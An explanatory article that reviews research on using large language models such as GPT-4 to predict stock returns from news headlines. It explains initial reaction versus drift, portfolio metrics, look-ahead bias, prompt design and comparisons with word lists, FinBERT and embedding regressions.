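# How Well Language Models Predict the Effect of News on Asset Prices

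## What is predicted and how success is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to forecast asset prices from news. They show a model a headline, ask whether it is good or bad for a company's shares, and compare the answer with what the share price did next. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 for headlines about 4,123 US companies. In the first price move after the news, shares whose headlines GPT-4 rated good beat shares whose headlines it rated bad on about nine days in ten. From that point to the end of the trading day, which is the only one of the two periods when a trader could have profited from the forecasts, they did so on fewer than six days in ten.

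### Why news moves prices

A share is a claim on a company's future cash. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, write its efficient price as an expectation:

P = E[v | public information]

Here v is the value of the future cash flows, and the expectation allows for the compensation that investors want for bearing risk. News changes the information, so the price should change too, but only in response to the part of the news that investors had not expected. For example, a 10 percent rise in profit is bad news if analysts expected 20 percent. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, classified 600 quarterly earnings announcements as good news if earnings beat the analysts' average forecast by more than 2.5 percent, bad news if they fell short by more than 2.5 percent, and neutral otherwise. This gave 189 good, 238 bad and 173 neutral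 announcements.

Market efficiency is the hypothesis that prices already reflect the available information, which implies that they adjust quickly to news. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013) explains that if investors could foresee a rise, they would buy immediately and push the price up until no foreseeable gain remained. Large companies' share prices now adjust extremely fast. Christensen and colleagues examined every trade and quote in 50 heavily traded US stocks from 2008 to 2020. Prices jumped in over 90 percent of the after-hours sessions with an earnings announcement, against 3.67 percent of those without one. Someone who traded in the direction of the earnings surprise at the first price after the release would have made 1.80 percent per trade. Paying the quoted prices and waiting five seconds cut that to 0.41 percent, and after longer delays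 no statistically significant gain remained.

A slower reader has something left to forecast only if the first move is too small, which economists call underreaction. He (2026), in *The Information Content of News Embeddings*, sets out a simple model of it, taken from earlier work on earnings. An announcement carries a surprise worth s. Each investor interprets it with some error, knows that, and therefore moves their own estimate by only a fraction κ of what they read:

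κ = σ²(surprise) / [σ²(surprise) + σ²(error)]

The price averages these estimates. With many investors, individual errors cancel out, but the price still underreacts at first because everyone discounts the news and no one learns from anyone else. The price moves by κs at once and by (1 − κ)s later. For a surprise worth 5 percent and κ = 0.9, it moves 4.5 percent at once and 0.5 percent later. Lopez-Lira and Tang give a related explanation in which some investors absorb the news immediately and others only in part. The faster investors do not fully correct the price because erratic trading by others makes it risky to bet on the correction.

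He measured the later move for Dow Jones headlines from 2004 to 2025, in basis points (bp, hundredths of a percent). After favourable changes in analysts' ratings, shares rose 231 bp by the first market opening and another 22 bp over the following day. After unfavourable changes, they fell 291 bp and then another 25 bp. In both cases, the later move was less than a tenth of the first. The later move can also go in the opposite direction. After reports of higher earnings, shares first rose 93 bp and then fell 20 bp over ten days.

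In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) studied 4.57 million articles. They found that prices underreacted to news with numbers in it, such as earnings, guidance and analyst actions, and overreacted to softer stories such as leadership changes. A trader who understands good news perfectly but buys after an overreaction loses money when the price falls back.

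### One announcement, from close to close

Take an invented company, Norvale Pumps, which raises its profit forecast at 7 a.m. on a Tuesday. The US stock market's regular session runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

| Time | Price (dollars) | Move since the previous price | What the move is | Can a reader who buys at the open earn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 p.m., close | 50.00 | | | |
| Tuesday 9:30 a.m., open | 52.00 | +4.00% | Initial reaction | No |
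| Tuesday 4 p.m., close | 52.26 | +0.50% | Drift | Yes |
| Wednesday 4 p.m., close | 52.39 | +0.25% | Drift, second day | Yes |

The initial reaction runs from the last price before the news to the first price at which a reader of the news could trade. Drift is any further move in the same direction. Tuesday's initial reaction of 4.00 percent and drift of 0.50 percent compound to a gain of 4.52 percent from close to close (1.0400 × 1.0050 = 1.0452). A study that scores a model on the whole return credits it with 4.52 percent, although a buyer at the open could have earned only 0.50 percent. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on the distinction between initial reaction and drift for this reason.

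Treating the open as the first tradable price is a convention. Pre-market trading starts at 4 a.m., so a program that read the Norvale release within a second could try to buy at 7:00:01, but it might find no shares for sale at the old price. Grégoire and Martineau (2017), in *How Is Earnings News Transmitted to Stock Prices?*, describe the after-hours market as very illiquid and find that prices there adjust to earnings news mostly through changed quotes, with few trades.

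This convention may become outdated, though, because major US exchanges planned to start trading 23 hours a day on weekdays from the evening of 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading through brokerages and banks had made up only 0.8 percent of volume that spring. The hour of release also matters. In *The Speed of the Market Reaction to Pre-Open versus Post-Close Earnings Announcements*, Lyle, Rigsby and colleagues (2018) found more unusual volatility and trading in the days after morning earnings releases than after evening ones. They attributed this to investors having less time to digest the news before the open. That explanation would make some drift more likely at Norvale.

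The start of the initial reaction is also hard to date. If word of the new forecast leaked on Monday, the price of 50.00 already reflects some of it. Kargarzadeh and colleagues added up returns in the direction of the news, starting five days before publication. The average total was 0.579 percent by the close of publication day but had fallen to 0.204 percent twenty days later. Some of the early move is anticipation, and some of it arises because journalists write about price moves that have already happened. A model that scores such an article as good news has not predicted the move.

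### From one share to a track record

Norvale's 0.50 percent rise on Tuesday may have little to do with the company itself. An abnormal return is the actual return minus the return expected without the event, which is usually estimated from the market's return. Suppose the market rose 0.20 percent between Tuesday's open and close, and Norvale's beta, the percentage its shares typically move when the market moves one percent, is 1.5. Norvale's expected return is then 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 percent, and its abnormal return is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 percent, or 20 bp. On a holding of 10,000 dollars, that is 20 dollars.

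The benchmark can be wrong, and the error adds up over long periods. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that small companies with purely neutral news trailed this kind of benchmark by 0.92 percent over the following month, and small companies with no news trailed it by 0.74 percent. The content of the news can't explain these shortfalls, so they point to an error in the benchmark. That error explains much of the apparent fall from 0.579 to 0.204 percent. It is about 5 bp a day, so it distorts a test that ends at Tuesday's close far less than one that runs for a month.

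Researchers usually judge a model by the return on a long-short portfolio rather than by single shares. The portfolio buys the shares with good scores and sells short those with bad scores (borrows them, sells them, and buys them back later). If the first group rises 0.10 percent and the second falls 0.25 percent, the portfolio earns 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 percent, or 35 bp. A general rise in the market produces gains on the shares bought and losses on those sold short, so its effects mostly cancel. For overnight news, Lopez-Lira and Tang report a return of 34 bp a day between the open and the close, before costs, with 8 bp from the shares bought and 26 bp from the shares sold short.

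The portfolio-day hit rate is the share of days on which such a portfolio made money. With 145 winning days out of 250, it is 58 percent. This can differ greatly from the share of headlines that the model got right. If a model judged 101 headlines a day, each with a 55 percent chance of a correct answer, and outcomes were independent and price moves equal in size, the portfolio would make money on about 84 percent of days, because a small edge across many headlines usually produces a net gain. Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample has close to 200 overnight headlines per trading day, before excluding those that GPT-4 marked as uncertain. Their hit rate of 93.3 percent for the initial reaction is therefore compatible with many misread headlines.

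A hit rate does not reflect the size of gains and losses, but the Sharpe ratio does. It divides the average return above the risk-free interest rate by the volatility of returns, and researchers state it per year. An average of 10 bp a day with a standard deviation of 100 bp gives 10 / 100 × √252 = 1.6, where 252 is the number of trading days in a year. Lopez-Lira and Tang report an average of 34 bp a day and a Sharpe ratio of 2.97, which implies a daily standard deviation of about 180 bp. If such returns followed a bell curve, 57 percent of days would be positive. They observed 58 percent, so the hit rate and the Sharpe ratio are consistent here.

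The information coefficient (IC) is the rank correlation between forecasts and later returns across all the shares on a given day, and calculating it doesn't require a portfolio. It ranges from −1, when the forecasts rank the shares in the reverse order of their returns, to 1, when the two orders match. If the forecasts rank five shares 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the returns rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the IC is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.80.

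Real values are much lower. He obtained an average IC of 0.027 for next-day forecasts based on embeddings (vectors of numbers that represent a text) from the language model Llama-2. A portfolio built on those forecasts, with about 49 shares on each side, still had a Sharpe ratio of 4.97 before costs, because weak forecasts spread over many shares can give a steady return. However, much of that return came from small companies, and the ratio was only 1.90 when holdings were weighted by company size.

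### What the model may already know

GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer. A transformer is a type of neural network that interprets each word using the words around it. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of web pages and other text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. None of this training is aimed at forecasting returns. Researchers use the model zero-shot when they give the released model a headline without training it on examples of the task. Most older methods needed thousands of past headlines paired with the returns that followed.

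A model's training text stops at a date called the training cutoff. For the version of GPT-4 that Lopez-Lira and Tang used, the cutoff was September 2021, and they tested it on headlines from October 2021 to May 2024. Testing on headlines from after the cutoff matters because a model might otherwise have seen the outcomes in training. If Norvale had made its announcement in March 2021, the training text might include a report in Wednesday's newspaper that Norvale shares closed up 4.5 percent. A model that has stored that report can give the right answer about Tuesday's headline by recall, without inference. This is memorisation, one source of look-ahead bias, the error that arises in a historical test when the forecaster has information from after the forecast date. Recall could inflate the drift figures just as easily as those for the initial reaction, since the newspaper covers the whole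 day. Dehkordi and colleagues could not rule out recall for any of the commercial models in their study, because the models came out in October 2026, after a test period that ended in July.

### Reading, prediction and profit

A study of this kind may claim that a model reads news correctly, that it predicts future returns, or that somebody could profit from its predictions. The Norvale example shows that the first two claims can be true without the third. The model labels the news "good" and the shares open 4 percent higher, so it read the news correctly. The shares then earn an abnormal return of 20 bp by the close, so the model also predicted a return. If trading costs total 25 bp, a trader who bought at the open and hedged against the market's move (by selling an index fund short, for instance) loses 5 bp. Without the hedge, the trader would gain 25 bp after the same costs, but only because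 the market rose that day.

How well a model predicts the initial price reaction is evidence of how well it reads the news. Lopez-Lira and Tang's long-short portfolio would have gained an average of 3.06 percent during the initial reaction to overnight news, though they say only someone with early access to the news could have earned that return. Strictly, this test measures agreement with the market's first response, which may be mistaken. It also may not test forecasting, because part of the overnight move has already happened when a model reads the news at 9:15 a.m., as in the test by Dehkordi and colleagues.

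A model can pass this test without predicting later price moves. Dehkordi and colleagues found this for three commercial models and the companies in the S&P 500 between January and July 2026. The models' readings had an IC of 0.074 to 0.077 with the move from the previous close to the open, and about zero with the move from the open to the close. This result is compatible with Lopez-Lira and Tang's, because most of the drift they found was in small companies and in earlier years.

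A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the market was slow to react. He found that Llama-2 embeddings of news more than three years old still predicted returns. Underreaction would have to last remarkably long to explain that. News about a company also describes lasting traits of its business, and those traits can go with higher or lower returns year after year, however quickly investors absorb each headline. He also suspects that some of Llama-2's advantage came from memorisation.

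Profit depends on factors that headlines don't contain, above all trading costs. Lopez-Lira and Tang reported the figure people usually quote, 34 bp a day, but concluded that only participants with very low costs, such as market makers (firms that continuously quote prices to buy and sell), could exploit it.

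## How a headline becomes a directional forecast

In these studies, the language model only interprets the headlines. Researchers first choose the headlines, identify the company each one concerns and determine when it became public. After the model responds, they convert its answer into a number and pair it with a return. A mistake in any of these steps can make the model appear to predict returns when it doesn't, or hide a real ability to predict them, even if it interprets the headlines well.

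### Selecting the headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang searched news sites for each listed company's ticker symbol and kept the headlines they could match to RavenPack, a commercial news database that supplies time stamps and company names. After several filters, 159,137 combinations of headline, company and date remained, about two thirds of them from press releases.

RavenPack rates how central a company is to a story on a scale from 0 to 100, and Lopez-Lira and Tang accepted only ratings of 100. Li, Qiao and Zheng (2025), in *Structured Event Representation and Stock Return Predictability*, used a cruder rule for articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and other newspapers. They looked for company names that appeared at least twice, allowing for small differences in spelling, and assigned each article only to the best match, so a takeover story counts for the buyer or the target but not both.

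Repeated stories are another problem, because one event gets counted several times. Lopez-Lira and Tang dropped a headline if RavenPack had recorded a similar event for the company within the previous 90 days. They also compared the spelling of headlines about the same company on the same day, and dropped the later of two if their similarity exceeded 0.6. Similarity is usually calculated by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to turn one headline into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracting the result from 1. "Norvale Pumps raises profit forecast" and "Norvale Pumps lifts profit forecast" are 4 edits apart and the longer has 36 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 4/36 = 0.89 and the second is dropped. "Pump maker Norvale sees higher earnings this year" reports the same news but is spelled too differently for this comparison to remove it, so only the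 90-day rule can.

Articles that explain a price move distort a test the most if they are left in the data. Johnsen and Shasharina, in *How We Tried to Teach Claude to Read Like an Analyst*, give the example of "Why Micron Stock Is Up Today", a headline that nobody writes until Micron has risen. A test that includes that day's rise would count the label "good news" as a successful forecast. Lopez-Lira and Tang removed RavenPack's two categories for stories about share gains and losses. Dehkordi and colleagues also removed articles that explain price moves, along with running market reports, which editors rewrite during the day under the original time stamp, so a report stamped 8 a.m. may describe a rally that began at noon.

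### From prompt to score

Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 the same prompt for each remaining headline, changing only the company's name and the headline. They told the model to forget earlier instructions, act as a financial expert with experience of recommending stocks, and judge whether the headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. GPT-4 had to answer YES for good news, NO for bad news or UNKNOWN if uncertain, then explain the answer in one short sentence. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, to zero, and used a fixed version of the model, gpt-4-0314, so that updates could not change the answers.

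One of their examples dates from December 2023: "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". Cigna and Humana are US health insurers. With Humana as the named company, GPT-4 answered NO, on the grounds that Humana's shares could lose the premium investors expected from an acquisition. The answer then becomes a score:

YES = 1, UNKNOWN = 0, NO = −1

Humana's score is therefore −1. RavenPack's sentiment tool gave the same headline +0.65 for Humana. The buyback benefits Cigna's shareholders but not Humana's, which shows why the prompt has to name a company when a headline mentions two.

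The average score across the whole sample was 0.31, and the median was 0. The average equals the share of YES answers minus the share of NO answers, and a median of 0 means that at most half of the answers were YES, so at most about 19 percent were NO. The short side of the portfolio, which earned most of the drift, was built from these NO answers.

A company can have several headlines in one night. *When Machines Disagree* (Cheng, Hu and Li, 2026), which uses headlines collected in the same way, averages a company's scores for each day, separately for overnight news and news during trading hours. Under that rule, a second overnight headline with a score of 1 would bring Humana's average to 0 and remove it from the portfolio. The three labels don't measure the size of the effect, so a lost takeover and a new office lease get equal weight in the average.

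### Matching the score to a return

Lopez-Lira and Tang treat anything released before 9 a.m. or after 4 p.m. as overnight news, which makes up 82 percent of their sample. The trade on this news runs from the next market opening to that day's close. For news during trading hours, they measure the initial reaction from the previous close to 15 minutes after the release. If a headline appears at 2 p.m., that window includes the whole morning of trading before it, so the model gets credit for agreeing with price moves that the headline did not cause.

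*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) pairs a headline from before 4 p.m. with the following day's return. For the Norvale announcement, released at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, that is Wednesday's return of 0.25 percent. Lopez-Lira and Tang's rule would instead use Tuesday's return from open to close, which was 0.50 percent. Both rules exclude the initial reaction of 4 percent, but they test forecasts against different parts of the drift.

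Either rule needs a reliable time of publication, but some articles carry only a date. If a program reads "Tuesday" as midnight at the start of Tuesday, an article written at 5 p.m. seems to have been available before the market opened, and its summary of the day's trading is scored as an accurate forecast. Dehkordi and colleagues avoid this by treating an article with only a date as available from the end of that day, and one with a rounded hour as available from the end of that hour. The test then uses some morning news a day late, which can make the results too pessimistic, but it never uses an article before it was published. Their conclusions did not change when they dropped all articles with rounded times.

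### Answers with size and probability

Some researchers ask the model for more than a label. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) prompts the model for a direction (0 for bearish, 1 for bullish) and a magnitude between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues ask for a label and a score from 0 to 100, with separate answers for the next day, week and month.

Dehkordi and colleagues used decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. They asked how a company's shares would perform over the next five trading days, relative to the market and the company's sector. The nine possible answers ran from a very large fall to a very large rise. Each level has a midpoint m, measured in typical daily moves of that share, and the forecast is the sum of probability times midpoint:

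N = Σ pₖmₖ

The middle level has a midpoint of 0, and the four levels on each side of it lie 0.75, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 typical moves away. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for Norvale, and zero for the two lowest levels:

| Midpoint | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Product | −0.075 | −0.038 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.175 |

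The products add up to 0.91, so the model's forecast is a rise of about nine tenths of a typical daily move, or about 1.1 percent if Norvale's typical move is 1.2 percent.

The sum ranks shares more finely than three labels do. But its accuracy as a forecast of the size of a move depends on the probabilities, and those from the commercial models were far too confident. Dehkordi and colleagues grouped the nine levels into a fall, no move and a rise, and compared the probability of each model's most probable outcome with how often that outcome occurred. The average gap was between 21 and 36 percentage points. Rescaling one model's probabilities using earlier data cut its gap from 26 points to about 16.

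They also found that when the input included the price move so far, the models' answers stayed close to that move. So they took the forecast only from the answer to the question asked before the open, after removing price moves from the text.

### Events in place of verdicts

Li and colleagues use GPT-3.5 to break each article into events rather than to give a verdict. Each event has a subject, an action and an object, such as (Norvale Pumps, raise, profit forecast). Their prompt specifies the format and includes worked examples. It also instructs the model to link each subject and object to its entry in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, so that "Donald Trump" and "President Trump" count as one person. A language model then checks the output against the article and the required format, and the researchers discard any output that keeps failing. This produced 6.2 million events for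 4,355 companies, or about 20 for each company on each day with news.

A separate neural network turns the events into a forecast. It represents every subject, action and object by a vector of numbers and combines them:

event = subject + action − object

The network then weights the company's events by their importance to that company and predicts its return. Training on past returns sets both the vectors and the weights. The same event can increase or lower the predicted return depending on its context. For example, "Walmart – raise – wage" usually increased it but sometimes lowered it.

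Li and colleagues trained the network on at least five years of data at a time and tested it on the next year, which gave forecasts for 2008 to 2022. They bought the fifth of shares with the highest predictions and sold short the fifth with the lowest. This earned 10.93 percent a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.78. When they began each trade one day later, the portfolio lost 3.1 percent a year, so a one-day dating error would be enough to overturn the result. Returns partly recovered with longer delays, which is hard to explain if the market simply absorbs the news over time. GPT-3.5 may also have drawn on information about later events, because its training text covers most of the test period. That risk is smaller when a model only extracts what an article states than when it judges the news.

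### How much the wording matters

Small changes to the prompt seem to have little effect on average results. When Lopez-Lira and Tang had GPT-4 give its reason before its answer for 1,000 headlines, the answers were very similar to the originals. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), which studies the US market as a whole, reports the same findings whether the prompt offers "good or bad", "positive or negative" or "optimistic or pessimistic".

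Individual forecasts are less stable than average scores. In *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasting questions, rephrasing a question while keeping its meaning changed 17 to 24 percent of the predictions. Small changes to the numbers, such as an extra decimal place, changed 7 to 9 percent. The average score barely moved because better and worse answers cancelled out. A backtest can therefore look robust to wording even if about one forecast in five would change when the question is rephrased.

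Assigning a role to the model has a more systematic effect. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) assigned twelve models roles, such as short seller or risk manager, and asked them for a neutral score between −1 and 1 on passages from 3,575 company filings. Across the four roles in their main comparison, the score shifted by 0.20 on average. Most of the shift (69 percent) remained when every role received identical passages, so it came mainly from how the models interpreted the text. When the researchers attributed a short seller's caution to the user instead of the model, the shift shrank by a median of 73 percent. Lopez-Lira and Tang also assign a role, "financial expert", so it may affect their scores too, although the numbers may not carry over to headlines, which are much shorter than filings.

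Prompting a model to be more cautious can also fail. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) compares prompting with directly turning down an internal feature associated with positive sentiment. With the feature turned down, the average same-day return rose from 0.95 to 1.05 percent for news labeled "positive" and from −0.94 to −0.67 percent for news labeled "negative". This would happen if mildly good items moved from the positive group to the negative one. Prompting produced unstable labels and largely eliminated the model's ability to predict returns.

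### Where neutral begins

The "neutral" label probably depends most on the prompt's wording, because someone has to decide how much a headline must contain before it counts as good or bad. Johnsen, a retired finance professor, and Shasharina, a physicist, tested two definitions with Anthropic's model Claude. Their strict prompt treated about 80 percent of news as neutral by default. A positive label required a specific, new and checkable event, such as an earnings beat with figures or an upgrade from a named firm. When they labelled headlines by hand, Shasharina called 69 percent positive and Johnsen 57 percent, while Claude called 12 percent positive.

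They concluded that Claude was too strict and wrote a looser prompt, which lowered the neutral default to about 50 percent and counted softer news, such as partnerships with no sum attached. Claude's agreement with Johnsen, an expert reader, rose from 36 to 43 percent, but its forecasts got worse. When they used both prompts to score 4,296 articles about eight companies over six weeks, the scores' correlation with the next day's returns was +0.24 for the strict prompt and −0.06 for the loose one.

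The sample is very small, with at most about 240 company-days from eight companies over six weeks, so the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.065. The loose prompt's −0.06 is therefore compatible with no relationship, and the claim that it pointed the wrong way is too strong. The strict prompt's result is borderline significant, with a p-value of about 0.05. The gap between the prompts is better evidence, since the strict prompt did better every time the authors resampled the data.

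Three stricter variants gave mixed results. Raising the neutral default to 90 percent produced a correlation of +0.29. Accepting only reported numbers that could be compared with expectations produced +0.34, but only 17 days had a signal. Accepting only stories from professional news wires reduced the correlation to zero, because it removed real events that other outlets had reported. Stricter rules probably help when they exclude cheerful commentary on price rises that have already happened.

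### Six services, one headline

Different models give different answers even when the wording is identical. Cheng and colleagues gave six services (OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral) 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024. When asked about the next day for the headline "AMC sells stake in Saudi Arabia joint venture, shifts to licensing partnership", four services answered "good", while Google and OpenAI answered "bad".

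To measure disagreement, the researchers coded bad, unknown and good as 1, 2 and 3 and took the standard deviation across the six answers. Five "good" answers and one "unknown" give 0.41, and the answers for the AMC headline give 1.03. The services mostly agreed about the next day, with an average standard deviation of 0.30, but often disagreed about the next week, where the average was 0.71. For the next month it was 0.34. The researchers also report these averages as 12, 39 and 15 percent of the average score, but those percentages would change if the scale ran from 0 to 2.

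Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to systematic differences in causal reasoning. Among the most disputed headlines, pairs of services that chose the same label named more similar causes (average similarity 0.39) than pairs that chose different labels (0.30). However, the prompt asked for the explanation after the label, so the explanations may just reflect the labels. The AMC example points to another source of disagreement. OpenAI and Azure ran the same model, gpt-4o-mini, according to slides that Cheng and colleagues presented in June 2026. With the temperature at zero, one still answered "bad" with a score of 40 and the other "good" with a score of 70, so the difference must come from chance or from how the two companies run the model.

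A one-standard-deviation rise in disagreement was nevertheless followed by returns that were 0.12 percent lower over the rest of the week, after the first trading day, and 0.33 percent lower over the rest of the month. Cheng and colleagues explain this with a 1977 theory that when opinions differ and short selling is difficult, optimists push the price too high, and it later falls. They believe investors now get their differing opinions partly from language models. As evidence, they found no such relation in 2012, before the models existed, and a 67 percent weaker effect on next-week returns during ChatGPT outages. The outage estimate is imprecise, with a t-statistic of 1.77.

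Hwang (2026), in *Discussion of “When Machines Disagree”*, recommended checking whether disagreement among the models tracks disagreement among real investors. Investors phrase their questions differently, and their chat histories and personal details can also affect the answers. Hwang also criticised the outage test for including OpenAI's answers at times when investors could not use ChatGPT, and proposed recalculating disagreement from the other five services.

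## Language models compared with older text classifiers

Economists were scoring news by computer fifteen years before ChatGPT appeared. Their methods are cheap to run, so a large language model has to predict returns better to be worth its cost. Its advantage depends on the method it is compared with. Simple word counts do badly in direct comparisons, but a regression on vectors from a language model comes close to GPT-4.

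### One headline, several classifiers

GPT-4 correctly classified the headline "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback" as bad news for Humana's shareholders.

The oldest method is a word list. A researcher counts the positive and negative words in a text and divides the difference by its length:

score = (positive words − negative words) / all words

Paul Tetlock's 2007 study of a *Wall Street Journal* market column used a general-purpose word list from psychology. Such lists count "liability" as negative, although in company accounts it is an ordinary term for a debt. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald therefore published word lists made for finance in 2011. The Cigna headline contains none of their positive or negative words, so it scores 0. If the editor had written "Cigna Abandons Humana Pursuit" and left the rest unchanged, "abandons" would count as one negative word out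 of eight, giving a score of −0.125, although the news would be the same. In *Sentiment trading with large language models*, Kirtac and Germano (2024) attribute this weakness to word counts ignoring word order and context.

Ke, Kelly and Xiu's *Predicting Returns with Text Data* lets past returns choose the words. The method keeps only words that appear unusually often in articles with positive returns, or unusually often in articles with negative ones. It then estimates how frequent each word is in very good and in very bad news. A new article receives the score p, between 0 and 1, that best explains its words if each word's frequency is

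p × (frequency in good news) + (1 − p) × (frequency in bad news)

Suppose that "buyback" makes up 2 percent of the kept words in good news and 1 percent in bad news, while "off" makes up 1 percent in good news and 1.75 percent in bad news. A headline containing each word once is most likely when its score, p, is 0.67, which is mildly good news. The method then moves the score partway back toward 0.5 because two words provide little evidence.

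FinBERT takes word order into account. It is a version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Unlike GPT models, which predict each word from the words before it, BERT is trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. This makes it an encoder, a network better suited to classifying text than to writing it. FinBERT has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with an unconfirmed estimate of 1.76 trillion for GPT-4. Its developers fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on financial sentences that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral. For the Cigna headline, it might return probabilities of 0.15 for positive, 0.25 for negative and 0.60 for neutral. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives a score of −0.10.

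That score would apply to Cigna as much as to Humana, because FinBERT receives the headline without a question about either company. The two word-based methods have the same limitation. Researchers usually avoid this problem by dropping stories that mention several companies. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) removed 1.14 million of 3.13 million news items this way. Dropping these stories is reasonable for a trading test, but it removes the takeover stories in which a prompt that names the company should help most.

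Commercial vendors score each company separately, but these scores can still have the wrong sign, as RavenPack's score of +0.65 for Humana did. RavenPack's formula is proprietary.

The last of the rivals uses a language model but never asks it anything. In *Expected Returns and Large Language Models*, Chen, Kelly and Xiu turn each article into an embedding and use the embeddings in a regression. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, who build on that work, describe the steps. The language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the article. The regression then finds one coefficient b for each number x in the vector:

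predicted return = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_D x_D

The coefficients minimise the squared forecast errors in past data plus a penalty, λ(b₁² + … + b_D²), which keeps thousands of coefficients from fitting chance patterns. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but if the Cigna headline's vector had two, 0.8 and −0.3, and the coefficients were 0.20 and 0.50 percent, the predicted return would be 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01 percent. Because the coefficients are fitted to returns, an upbeat text can get a negative forecast if similar texts preceded price falls.

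### Twelve language models on the same headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang ran GPT-4 and eleven other language models on the same overnight headlines, built a long-short portfolio from each model's scores, and added two embedding regressions. The table shows their results before trading costs, omitting four of the weaker or intermediate models. Hit rates are by portfolio-day.

| Method | Hit rate, initial reaction | Hit rate, drift | Drift return per day (bp) | Drift Sharpe ratio | Shares bought / sold short per day |
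|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 58% | 34 | 2.97 | 69 / 20 |
| OpenAI embeddings with regression | 85% | 60% | 23 | 2.53 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 56% | 29 | 1.66 | 48 / 6 |
| MiniLM embeddings with regression | 80% | 57% | 11 | 1.42 | – |
| DistilBART-MNLI | 87% | 56% | 14 | 1.26 | 112 / 16 |
| BART-Large | 86% | 57% | 12 | 1.05 | 110 / 19 |
| BERT-Large | 70% | 50% | 16 | 1.05 | 124 / 2 |
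| Llama2-70B | 86% | 53% | 14 | 0.97 | 126 / 7 |
| GPT-2 | 55% | 53% | −1 | −0.11 | 82 / 18 |
| FinBERT | 90% | 48% | −7 | −0.33 | 21 / 8 |

BART-Large and its compressed version, DistilBART-MNLI, each have at most 400 million parameters. Their last round of training trained them to predict whether one sentence follows from another, so a researcher can use them to test whether a statement such as "this is good news for Humana" follows from a headline.

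With 670 trading days, the standard error of each Sharpe ratio is about 0.6. GPT-4's ratio of 2.97 is therefore far above zero, while FinBERT's −0.33 is indistinguishable from zero. The order of models with similar ratios means little. BERT-Large reached 1.05 with a drift hit rate of 50 percent and only two shares on the short side, which shows how much a few lucky trades can raise a weak classifier's ratio.

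FinBERT's hit rate on the initial reaction was 90 percent, close to GPT-4's, so its positive and negative labels seem to be accurate. But it rated 75 percent of the overnight news neutral, and its portfolio held only about 29 shares a day. Lopez-Lira and Tang warn that this makes the comparison with other models less reliable. The result is evidence that FinBERT's labels did not predict drift in this test, but only weak evidence that they cannot predict it at all.

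GPT-3.5 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, compared with 2.97 for GPT-4, and much of the difference comes from how rarely GPT-3.5 answered NO. It sold only six companies short on an average day, which made its returns much more volatile than GPT-4's. Its average drift return was 29 bp a day, not far below GPT-4's 34 bp. With GPT-4's volatility, its Sharpe ratio would have been about 2.5.

Lopez-Lira and Tang compared the two models headline by headline and found that GPT-4's advantage was 12.2 bp for the initial reaction and 4.9 bp for the drift. The advantage for the initial reaction was largest for reports of share dealing by company insiders (25.2 bp), and the advantage for the drift was largest for news that a company would take part in a healthcare conference (20.4 bp). Both advantages were close to zero for dividend announcements, which even a modest classifier can get right.

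They conclude that forecasting ability generally increases with model size. GPT-4, the largest model, did best, and the small GPT-1, GPT-2 and base BERT models failed. Size and performance are less closely related among the models in between. Llama2-70B has at least 175 times as many parameters as either BART model, but its Sharpe ratio is no higher, even though its training text ran to September 2022 and so overlapped with the first year of the test.

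On some subsets of the headlines, a small model, BART-Large, matched or beat GPT-3.5. For articles by journalists, BART-Large had a Sharpe ratio of 1.60 and GPT-3.5 had 1.55. For companies' press releases, the ratios were 1.30 and 0.66. GPT-4 beat both models on both subsets, with ratios of 2.23 for articles and 1.96 for press releases.

A logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings came closest to matching GPT-4. The regression estimated the probabilities of a rise, a fall and no clear move. It made money on 59.9 percent of days, against 58.1 percent for GPT-4. It earned a third less per day, but its returns were steadier, and its Sharpe ratio of 2.53 was less than one standard error below GPT-4's 2.97. Lopez-Lira and Tang used a weak version of the method, a standard regression with at most ten fitting steps, and describe the results as a lower bound. The prompt for GPT-4 could also have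 been better.

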